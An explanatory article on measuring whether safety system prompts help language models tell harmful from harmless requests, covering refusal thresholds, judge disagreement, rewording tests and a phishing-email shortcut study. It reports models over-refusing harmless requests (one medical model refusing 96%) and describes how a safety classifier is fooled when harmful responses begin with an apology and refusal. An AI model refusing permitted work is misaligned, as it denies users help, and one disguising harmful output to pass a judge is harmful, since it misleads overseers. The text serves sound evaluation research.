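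Small samples make d′ unreliable. With 100 requests of each kind, each d′ in the example has a standard error of more than 0.2, so the difference between 2.12 and 2.17 is well within sampling error. The formula also fails when a model refuses all the requests or none, because z is then infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. This turns 50 refusals out of 50 into 99.0% and 300 out of 300 into 99.8%, which alone raises d′ by 0.6. Near-perfect scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. The paper also includes a check that doesn't assume bell curves, which compares how many requests in each set went from answered to refused with how many went the other way.

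### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make it more likely to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on eight small open models. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as capturing a person and capturing precious moments with a camera. They kept 100 questions of each kind, ran them without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to answer.

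Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate clusters. Adding a prompt moved both clusters in similar directions, towards the region where the model tends to refuse, but didn't make them noticeably easier to separate. This favours the second idea, though the researchers judged the separation by eye from two-dimensional plots of the activations.

The effect on the answers depended on the model. Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding its developer's standard one could not reduce compliance further, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. When the researchers gave the same prompt to a Mistral model, compliance with harmful questions fell from 27% to zero, and refusals of harmless ones rose only from zero to 2%. Testing only harmful questions would have shown the benefit for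 Mistral but not the extra refusals from Llama 2.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to move the two clusters apart with a method called directed representation optimisation, or DRO. It takes the vectors that represent the prompt's words inside the model and adjusts them directly. A simple statistical model first learns to calculate a refusal score from the activations. For each question, Δ is the change in that score when the adjusted prompt replaces the original. The main part of the training minimises

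−log σ(Δ) for a harmful question, and −log σ(−Δ) for a harmless one,

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first expression shrinks as harmful questions move towards refusal, and the second shrinks as harmless questions move away from it. Another term penalises unrelated changes to the activations. Without that term, the quality of the models' ordinary answers dropped.

Starting from the standard Llama prompt, DRO cut average compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench, a public suite, from 10.3% to 1.4%. It also cut refusals of 100 new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. Lowering the model's threshold for refusing could not have reduced both rates. But when the researchers converted the adjusted vectors back into the nearest words, they got almost exactly the original prompt. The improvement had no equivalent wording, so a developer who can only send text through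 an API can't use it.

Later work suggests that a single fixed prompt leaves little room for this kind of improvement, even in vector form. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Across five models on the JailbreakBench suite, the gap averaged 41 points with a written prompt, 47 with one set of trained vectors, and 83 with Sysformer, a small network that adjusts the vectors for each message. The researchers trained the fixed vectors with their own objectives, so the comparison is not an exact repeat of DRO. The test also contained only 30 harmless requests.

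### Thirteen models and eight kinds of prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied signal detection to ordinary written prompts. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help. Each prompt had three versions, which were vague, explicit, and explicit with a default for uncertain cases. They tested ten open models on 850 requests from two public suites, and three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

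The prompt's priority explained 28.6% of the variation in the threshold that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′. All 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing with the refusal prompts (0.30 on average) than with the answering prompts (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt did.

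More explicit prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, without reliably improving discrimination. This is not very surprising, because the default for uncertain cases could be an instruction to refuse. A more serious limitation is that the study calculates d′ from refusals alone. If a prompt leads a model to answer a dangerous request with a clarifying question or a harmless alternative, the response counts as a failure to refuse, and d′ falls even though the response does no harm. This may partly explain why the clarification prompts had a lower d′ (2.28) than the answering prompts (2.46).

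The trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests can be even worse for models that take images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent safety gains from system prompts across four such models. With one of the prompts, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test set.

### Three more favourable tests

A student in a Harvard course on AI alignment compared prompting with safety training. The student tested two small models with no system prompt and with every combination of three texts: a few sentences of safety advice, eight general principles, and thirty lines of specific rules. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had more. The test used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sounded risky. With suitable prompts, the first model came within 5% of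 RealSafe-R1's refusal rate on harmful requests. It refused about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe-R1 did, and between a tenth and a fifth as many of the other harmless ones.

The prompts had a large effect on harmful requests, but the comparison with RealSafe-R1 is biased in their favour. RealSafe-R1 refused 98 to 100% of the hardest harmless requests, so it was easy to beat on that measure, and the two models had different base models. The few sentences of general advice noticeably increased refusals of harmless requests, perhaps because they left so much for the model to decide. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, system prompts increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The main experiment is good evidence that a prompt can compete with clumsy safety training, but weaker evidence that a prompt helps a model tell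 harmful requests from harmless ones.

The second test has stronger results. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a text, so a model had to combine them to discover the aim. They added a system prompt that told the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. On the hardest task for GPT-4.1, with a text of about 64,000 tokens, safe responses rose from 13% to 67%. The researchers also ran 100 sensitive but harmless requests at three text lengths. The table gives each model's averages and a rough d′ calculated from them.

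| Model | Safe responses to harmful tasks | Refusals of harmless requests | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 2.8 → 3.4 |

GPT-4.1 improved greatly without refusing more harmless requests. Part of the other two models' gain came from refusing more readily, and GPT-5.2 refused almost six times as many harmless requests as before, but d′ rose for them too. These results probably differ from Gupta and Tanwisuth's because the task was different. When a request states its aim openly, a model can usually recognise the harm already, so a prompt can do little except move the threshold for refusing. In this test, the models had to work out the aim, and the prompt told them to look for it.

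However, the scoring was generous for both harmful and harmless requests. A response counted as unsafe only if it got the worst of five scores, so an answer with some prohibited content could still count as safe. On harmless requests, only complete refusals counted against the prompt. This makes the size of the rise in d′ uncertain, although generous scoring is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4.1's improvement.

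In the third test, the gain was small. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) simulated a hospital robot controlled by a language model. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it generated 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure. The researchers tested a self-reminder on the 17 models that had violated medical ethics on more than 80% of the harmful instructions. The reminder, placed in both the system prompt and the user's message, told the model to be responsible. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and 15 of the models improved.

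Over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, with no significant change overall. But one medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. It was also still unsafe, since all 17 models had a violation rate of at least 71.9% with the reminder. A developer choosing a prompt needs results for the model they will use, because an average over other models can miss a failure of this size.

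Across all 72 models in the study, safer models did not refuse noticeably more harmless instructions. But among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions (a rank correlation of −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern. Comparing unrelated models can therefore hide a trade-off that appears within a model family. The trade-off may also appear between two prompts on the same model, since they have even more in common than two models from the same family.

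### How tuning can fool the judge

A developer who tries many prompts against one judge will tend to keep wording that suits that judge, including wording that exploits its mistakes.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a safety classifier error that tuning could easily exploit. They added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, had correctly flagged 67.4% of the original responses. When each response began with an apology and a refusal, WildGuard changed its verdict to "unharmful" on 37.7% of all the responses, more than half of those it had flagged. Adding unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed almost none of the verdicts.

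The cause was probably the classifier's training data. All 10,651 refusals in it were labelled "unharmful", so the classifier could learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses barely had the problem.

A tuned prompt might lead a model to begin sensitive answers by stating its limits and then give the same harmful help as before. If WildGuard were the judge and behaved as it did in this experiment, the measured unsafe rate on those responses would fall from 67% to 30% with no reduction in harm. The false improvement would also appear on held-out requests, because WildGuard would misjudge those responses in the same way.

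Keyword scoring is even easier to fool. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Zheng and colleagues found that this didn't work for harmful requests, because models refuse in too many ways and sometimes begin with a refusal before complying. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise rejects fixed rules as too crude for soft refusals, partial help and answers that comply after a safety warning. Keyword scoring can also fail on harmless requests. If the list contains "sorry", it counts as a refusal when a bank chatbot tells a widow it is sorry for her loss and explains how to close her husband's account.

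A response that doesn't refuse an unsafe request isn't necessarily harmful. In one experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a classifier labelled only 62% of a small model's non-refusals to unsafe requests as harmful. When the researchers made the responses begin with different words, the share ranged from zero, among only seven non-refusals, to 89%. A change in refusals can therefore be a poor guide to the change in harm, especially when a new prompt also alters how responses begin. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) comes closer to measuring harm by instructing its judge to ignore disclaimers and refusal statements and to decide whether the response could substantially help the user.

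Another problem arises when one classifier both filters the responses and scores them, as in Abdulkadir's search over safety prompts. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful responses and the classifier can detect 80 of them. It blocks those 80, then scores the other 20 as safe because it can't detect them, so the measured unsafe rate is zero. A different judge that also missed a fifth of harmful responses, but whose errors were independent of the classifier's, would detect about 16 of the 20.

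### A second judge and a blind human check

The first check is to score the same responses with another judge, preferably from a different vendor and not from the same family as the model under test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* uses one judge from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, to reduce the risk that a judge applies the same standard of safety as the tested model. The developer should calculate the gain separately for each judge. If the gain is much smaller with the judge not used in tuning, the prompt has probably been fitted to the judge that was.

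Two judges will often agree by chance, particularly when both call most responses safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the invented example below, two judges label 100 responses from each prompt.

| Responses | Unsafe, first judge | Unsafe, second judge | Unsafe, both | Agreement | Kappa |
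|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 30 | 31 | 29 | 97% | 0.93 |
| Tuned prompt | 6 | 22 | 6 | 84% | 0.37 |
| All 200 together | 36 | 53 | 35 | 90.5% | 0.73 |

The gain is 24 points according to the first judge but only 9 according to the second. The judges agree well on the baseline prompt but poorly on the tuned one, and the fairly high combined kappa of 0.73 hides this difference. Evaluations should therefore report kappa separately for each prompt. They should also include the raw counts, since kappa can be low just because unsafe responses are rare.

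Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. In the long-context study, Fu and colleagues compared three judges, one from Google and two from OpenAI, and every pair had a kappa above 0.92. They caution that the judges could still be mistaken, particularly about responses that only partly fulfil a harmful request. Feng and colleagues found the refusal mistake in classifiers from several developers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so judges from two vendors can agree because they make the same mistake.

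For this reason, people should label some of the responses as well. The developer mixes responses from both prompts and hides from the labellers which prompt produced each one and what the judge decided. Labellers may still recognise responses from the tuned prompt if it gives every answer a similar opening. At least two people should label some of the same responses, so that the developer can report a kappa for the humans too. If they can't agree on what is unsafe, the developer should improve the written standard before concluding that the judge is at fault.

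The sample has to include responses that the judge passed, because any harm it missed will be among them. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 responses and passes the other 940. If people find five harmful responses in a random 100 of those 940, the judge has probably missed about 47, nearly as many as it flagged.

The hand-checked sample also has to be large enough for the size of the gain. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses by hand and found their judgements "qualitatively consistent" with the automated scores, but they gave no kappa. Even if all 45 judgements had agreed, the judge's error rate could still be almost 7% by the rule of three, which is more than the self-reminder's whole effect of 5.5 points. Errors that affect both prompts equally would largely cancel out of the comparison, but to check that they do, the developer needs enough human labels from each prompt to estimate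 the judge's error rate on each.

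## Rewording the requests and the prompt

Held-out requests often share the suite's style, but real users write in many styles. One customer asks the imaginary bank how to close her late husband's account, and another types "need to shut an account, was my husbands, he passed". If the tuned prompt handles only the first message well, its score overstates how well it works for customers.

In a rewording re-test, a developer rewords each request without changing its aim, then measures how much of the gain from tuning remains. The developer can also reword the system prompt to learn whether the gain comes from a rule or from its exact wording.

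### Writing the new wordings

The developer should write the rewordings before the test starts and use the same text to test both prompts. Anyone who writes them while reading replies produced under the tuned prompt may unintentionally favour messages that it handles unusually well or badly. The tested model also should not do the rewording as part of its task. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that the result then depends on how well the model can rephrase or translate as well as on how safe it is.

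A fair rewording keeps the harmful aim and adds no new pressure. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes instructions for a model to rephrase harmful requests without softening them, adding persuasion, role-play, urgency or excuses, or more than doubling their length. Adding an excuse makes a request more like an attack, and softening it makes it easier to answer safely, so either would change the unsafe rate for reasons that have little to do with wording.

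The next step is to check that each rewording still means the same thing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, did this for 285 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each question once and was told to keep the setting, the numbers and both options. Two models from other companies then compared each rewording with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts. This left 262 questions, on which four tested models showed no statistically reliable change in behaviour. The paper limits that conclusion to the rewordings it used.

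Rewordings by a language model may be too tidy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. They also tried changes to individual words, such as typos and odd spacing, and the most harmful of these lowered accuracy by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. They tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but a developer rewording safety tests has the same reason to include typos and clumsy phrasing.

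The last step is to run the original wording several times, to measure how much the responses vary anyway.

### Five wordings of 370 harmful requests

Zhou and colleagues followed all of these steps on a safety test. They took 370 harmful requests from two public suites, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence, and prepared five forms of each:

- the original English
- an English paraphrase, made by translating the request into another language and back
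- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question.

Machine translation produced most of the rewordings because it processes harmful text that a safety-trained chatbot would refuse. The researchers then sent all 1,850 messages to five models with the same system prompt, and a Claude model judged the responses.

The average unsafe rate changed little. Across the five models, it was between 8% and 13% for every form, and the original wording was near the top of that range at 12.4%. Of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original on a single model, only six showed a statistically significant difference, and five of those were reductions. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests became unsafe and responses to two became safe.

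Results for individual requests changed much more than the averages did. The table shows the share of the 370 requests that got an unsafe response in the original wording, in the worst single form, and in at least one of the five forms. Zhou and colleagues call this last figure the union.

| Model | Original | Worst single form | Union of all five | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
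| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The share of requests that failed in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the share that failed in the worst single form, because different requests failed in different forms.

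Harmless requests were about as sensitive to rewording as harmful ones, though the two sets cover different topics, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a public suite of questions that sound risky. Depending on the model, 6 to 18% of them got an answer in the original wording and a refusal in another. Rewording therefore seems to make responses less predictable in both directions. Because an ordinary over-refusal rate can't measure this, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests groups of paraphrases of the same harmless request to find where a small change of wording turns an answer into a refusal.

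Changes in meaning explain little of the result. The judge found that 92 to 94% of the translation-based rewordings kept the original intent, compared with 82% of the indirect questions. When the researchers dropped the rewordings that had lost the original intent, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. Changes in meaning affect the averages more. Indirect questions had the lowest unsafe rate, partly because some had become milder requests.

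The study covers less than its five forms suggest. Three of the four rewordings rely on the same machine-translation tools, and two of those use Chinese, so the results provide little evidence about slang, typos or other languages. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

The largest gap, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is the hardest to interpret. The model refused fewer requests in Chinese than in English (59% against 71%) but also gave fewer unsafe responses (8% against 15%), so about a third of its Chinese responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. The researchers capped responses at 256 tokens and acknowledge that this may have cut off some answers before any harmful detail appeared.

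The experiment's most important limitation for prompt tuning is that every model had the same system prompt throughout. The experiment therefore measures how fragile a safety score is, but not whether tuning makes the score more or less fragile. Testing that would require running both a baseline prompt and a tuned prompt on all five forms.

### How much changes without rewording

A union can't be lower than the worst of its parts, so the gaps in the table would mean little if repeating one wording produced similar ones. Suppose a request has a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe response each time. The chance of at least one unsafe response in five tries is

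1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23%.

Sending the same message five times would seem to expose many failures that sending it once had missed. The noise floor is the number of new failures that appear when the wording stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much replies vary without rewording by sending the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's replies vary least. DeepSeek's replies still differed in wording 98% of the time, but no safety label changed for any of the 370 requests on either model. Ordinary variation therefore can't explain the new failures on those two models. They did not measure this variation for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

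Not every model has a noise floor of zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests five times each on four small open models. Even at temperature 0, the label changed at least once for 5 to 12% of the requests, depending on the model, and at temperature 1 for about 13 to 24%.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Larsen's judge chose among three labels (refuse, partial and comply), so a reply's label could change in more ways. The judge also ran at temperature 1, and its labels varied. One model gave exactly the same reply five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. Copyright requests were another large source of instability, and Zhou's four categories leave them out. The noise floor therefore depends on the model, the judge, the settings and the requests,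 so a developer can't use a figure from someone else's experiment.

Higher temperatures require more repeats. For one of Larsen's models, a single run matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three runs raised the match at temperature 1 to 94.8%. Since most chatbots don't run at temperature 0, a developer should repeat the original wording at the product's own settings, at least as many times as there are forms in the union.

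Repeating a test doesn't reveal whether the judge makes more mistakes on some wordings than on others. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested for this by rewording refusals and scoring them with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The refusals listed in the paper had average safety scores above 0.95 out of 1, but for at least one request, each rewording moved the score by more than 0.94. If new wordings of a request change the style of the replies, the judge's mistakes could look like a change in how safely the model behaves.

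Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labeller and the judge agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.86 overall and at least 0.81 in each of English, Chinese and the mixture. The judge is therefore unlikely to have simply misread the Chinese responses, though a single labeller can't settle every borderline case.

### When to use an average and when to use a union

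The two measures can give quite different estimates of how much a tuned prompt improves on a baseline. In this invented example, a developer tests 100 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four rewordings.

| Measure | Baseline prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, original wording | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Unsafe, average of the four rewordings | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
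| Unsafe in at least one of the five wordings | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

The retained gain is 50% on the average and 25% on the union, and both figures are correct. The average estimates how often a person who sends one message in their own words will get an unsafe response. The bank would use it to predict how many incidents the new prompt will prevent in a month, if the rewordings resemble what its customers write.

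The union counts the requests on which the model fails for at least one tested wording. It matters when a single failure is enough to do serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon, and when people can try again or many people want the same thing. In the example, the tuned prompt makes any one message less likely to succeed, but it fully protects only four more requests out of 100 than the baseline prompt. Even the union understates what a determined attacker could find, since an attacker can try more than five wordings.

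A similar choice arises for harmless requests. The average over-refusal rate estimates how often the model turns customers away. The union identifies subjects on which some customers get help and others don't, only because they worded the question differently.

The number of requests that fail in at least one wording grows as wordings are added, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tested. In Zhou's experiment, testing a single wording caught on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three caught 85%. The researchers warn against treating three as a general rule, because their wordings aren't a sample of all the ways to phrase a request. The baseline and tuned prompts need to be tested with the same wordings and the same number of runs.

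Rewordings also don't enlarge the sample as much as they seem to. Five versions of one request are likely to succeed or fail together, so 370 requests in five forms each contain less information than 1,850 unrelated ones. Zhou and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole requests, keeping all forms of each request together. A developer should do the same, because treating the forms as unrelated requests would make the margins too narrow.

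### Does the exact wording of an instruction matter?

Users can't reword the system prompt, so they still benefit from a gain that depends on its exact words. But such a gain may disappear when someone tidies up or translates the prompt, or when the company that runs the model releases a new version. If a faithful paraphrase of the tuned prompt loses the gain, the gain came from the exact wording rather than the rule it expresses.

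Research on older models gave good reason to worry about this. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that changes to capitals, spaces or separators could greatly affect accuracy. For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues collected about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for a range of tasks and tested 20 models. One task was to write a word that excludes a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by an average of 46 points and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28.

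Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. If a test accepts only one form of answer, a new instruction can lead a model to give the right answer in a format that is scored as wrong. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching on two of their three benchmarks, so the objection applies to part of their work.

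Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one science test, they first scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across versions.

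This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate differences in average accuracy, but weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter for individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 versions, and the verdict was the same for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, the answer was right under some versions and wrong under others. The researchers present the 73% as a sign of stability, but a safety team would be concerned if more than a quarter of its test results could change with the wording.

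Zhou's results show the same pattern of fairly steady averages and unstable items, and rigid scoring can't be the cause there. The judge read each response for harmful content, and a person confirmed most of its verdicts in the sample. Zhou and colleagues also tried a detector that searches for set phrases, and it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe. Rigid scoring would therefore have hidden almost all the failures on their test instead of exaggerating the effect of wording.

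A judge model that replaces a rigid rule also needs its own instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of these instructions with the same definition of harm and had one Claude model apply each version to the same responses. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in surface wording alone shifted measured rates by up to 20 percentage points.

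Copyright requests produced most of that variation. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. The problem is therefore worst where people also disagree about what counts as harm, and it threatens Zhou's results less because they include no copyright requests. *JudgeSense* (2026) responds to Hua's argument by proposing that evaluators measure a judge's sensitivity before relying on that judge. A developer who compares two system prompts should at least keep the judge's instructions fixed, and ideally repeat the comparison with those instructions reworded.

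### Paraphrasing the tuned prompt

Newer experiments on paraphrased instructions mostly find small effects. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy at mathematics changed only modestly across five paraphrases of its system prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), a program that tunes prompts gave stable results when the researchers paraphrased the program's own instructions.

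Individual labels are again less stable than averages. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled work tasks as exposed to automation or not. GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of the system prompt that kept every rule and numerical threshold but changed the wording, sentence structure and order of sections. On 1,000 tasks, 84 to 89% of the labels matched those from the original prompt. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs.

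None of these three experiments concerns safety. Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts and refusals comes closer, since it used three wordings of each instruction. But they pooled the three wordings before calculating their main results, so those results show the effect of changing an instruction, not of rewording it. A paraphrase can also easily change the rule itself. Two of their short refusal prompts were "Be safety-first when responding" and "Avoid helping with unsafe requests", which a model could reasonably treat as different instructions.

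A developer therefore has to run this test on their own prompt. The first step is to list everything a paraphrase must preserve, including rules, exceptions, thresholds and defaults. The bank's rule, for example, covers accounts that belong to other people. A paraphrase about accounts "not in the customer's sole name" would also block joint account holders, so any change in the score could come from the new rule rather than from the wording. Someone other than the writer should check each paraphrase against the list.

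The developer then runs the baseline prompt, the tuned prompt and, say, five paraphrases of the tuned prompt on held-out requests, both harmful and harmless. The suite itself is unsuitable for this comparison because the tuned wording may have scored best on it partly by luck.

Suppose the unsafe rate on the held-out items is 30% with the baseline prompt and 12% with the tuned prompt. If paraphrases of the tuned prompt average 13%, they keep 17 of the 18 points of gain, so the gain probably comes from the rule rather than its exact wording. If they average 27%, they keep only three points, and most of the gain depends on the exact words. The developer should also look at the individual scores, because an average of 21% could mean that every paraphrase keeps half the gain, or that half of them keep all of it and the rest keep none.

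Paraphrasing the baseline prompt is equally useful. If five faithful paraphrases have unsafe rates between 22% and 34%, a random rewording could do as well as a tuned prompt with a rate of 24%.

A developer who has several candidate rules can also take their paraphrases into account when choosing between them. Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score, which they designed for choosing between models:

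combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

"Best" is the highest share of safe responses that any wording of a rule achieves, and "average" is the mean over all its wordings. A rule with a best of 0.94 and an average of 0.92 scores 0.94 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.92. A second rule with a best of 0.96 and an average of 0.76 scores 0.96 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.77. The second rule has the better single wording, but the first is more likely to keep working after someone rewords it.

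If only one wording of the prompt works, the developer can still ship it, provided that the gain persists on held-out and reworded requests. They should then treat the prompt as fragile and rerun the tests after every model update and after any change to the prompt, even to its punctuation.

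## Testing for a shortcut: the email phishing study

A held-out set and a set of rewordings can both repeat a pattern in the original suite. If almost every harmful item has a feature that the harmless items lack (a shortcut cue), a tuned prompt can raise the score by directing the model to that cue, even if it is a poor guide to harm elsewhere. New items from the same source usually follow the same pattern, so the gain carries over to them. To learn how much of the gain depends on the cue, a developer has to run a cue-reversal test, which means writing harmful items without the cue and harmless items with it, then re-testing on them.

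Researchers found shortcuts in trained models long before they worried about system prompts. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised that BERT, an early Google language model, scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, only three points below untrained people. They traced the entire result to statistical cues in the test. On a new version designed to defeat those cues, every model they tried did no better than chance. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that BERT did very poorly on a test they filled with cases where simple rules of thumb fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because it uses the same words.

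A system prompt can state a shortcut in plain English, whereas BERT learned its shortcuts in training, where nobody could read them. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), Ron Litvak tuned a prompt for spotting phishing emails, got excellent results, and then showed how much those results depended on a single cue.

### The emails and the prompts

Litvak studied assistants that read a person's email and decide whether to click the links. The benchmark, PhishNChips, contains 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and 1,000 legitimate ones. All 2,000 are synthetic, though the phishing emails contain real malicious links from public lists. Eleven fast, fairly cheap models judged every email under each of ten prompts, for 220,000 judgments in total. Approving a phishing email is the unsafe response, and blocking a legitimate one is a false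 alarm.

Six of the prompts set a general attitude. With the one that put security first, models on average missed 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate mail. With one that stressed efficiency, they missed 55% and blocked 26%. With the baseline prompt, which contained only the question of whether the user should click, they missed 43% and blocked 23%. GPT-4o-mini missed anywhere from under 1% to 97% of phishing, depending on the prompt.

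The prompts also differed in the text placed around each email, so Litvak varied the system prompt and this surrounding text separately on two Gemini models. A security-focused system prompt raised the phishing detection rate by 32 and 37 percentage points, while similar wording around the email raised it by 1 and 11 points.

### Three rounds of tuning

Litvak tuned the prompt on the Gemini models. The first round combined a security-focused system prompt with more balanced wording around the email. With these changes, the models caught about 80% of phishing emails, with a 9% false alarm rate.

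The second round focused on signs that attackers would find hard to fake. Every email address and every link contains a domain, the name of the site or organisation it belongs to. In most phishing emails, the link leads to a different domain from the sender's. The new prompt told the model to base its decision primarily on whether the two domains were consistent. With this rule, Gemini 3 Flash caught 81.8% of phishing emails, with a false alarm rate of only 1.0%. With a third version of the prompt, which also warned the model not to trust an email's content, it caught 88%, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

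Litvak then ran the unchanged prompts on all 11 models. GPT-4o-mini improved the most. It caught an average of 32.8% of phishing emails under the six general prompts. With the domain rule, it caught 93.7%, with 3.8% false alarms.

The rule would also have passed a check on harmless items. Compared with the baseline prompt, it raised the average share of phishing caught across the 11 models from about 57% to 82% and cut false alarms from 23% to about 8%. By the d′ measure used earlier, the models seemed to have become far better at telling phishing from harmless email.

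### When the cue points the wrong way

An attacker can use one domain for both the sender's address and the link. Of the 1,000 phishing emails in the benchmark, 73 have matching domains. The table gives the share of phishing emails caught, averaged across the 11 models.

| Prompt | Domains differ (927 emails) | Domains match (73 emails) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.9% | 81.2% | +26.3 points |
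| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% | +3.5 points |
| Domain rule | 84.6% | 43.1% | −41.5 points |
| Domain rule, with a warning about content | 92.4% | 46.5% | −46.0 points |
| Domain rule, block if in any doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% | −10.7 points |

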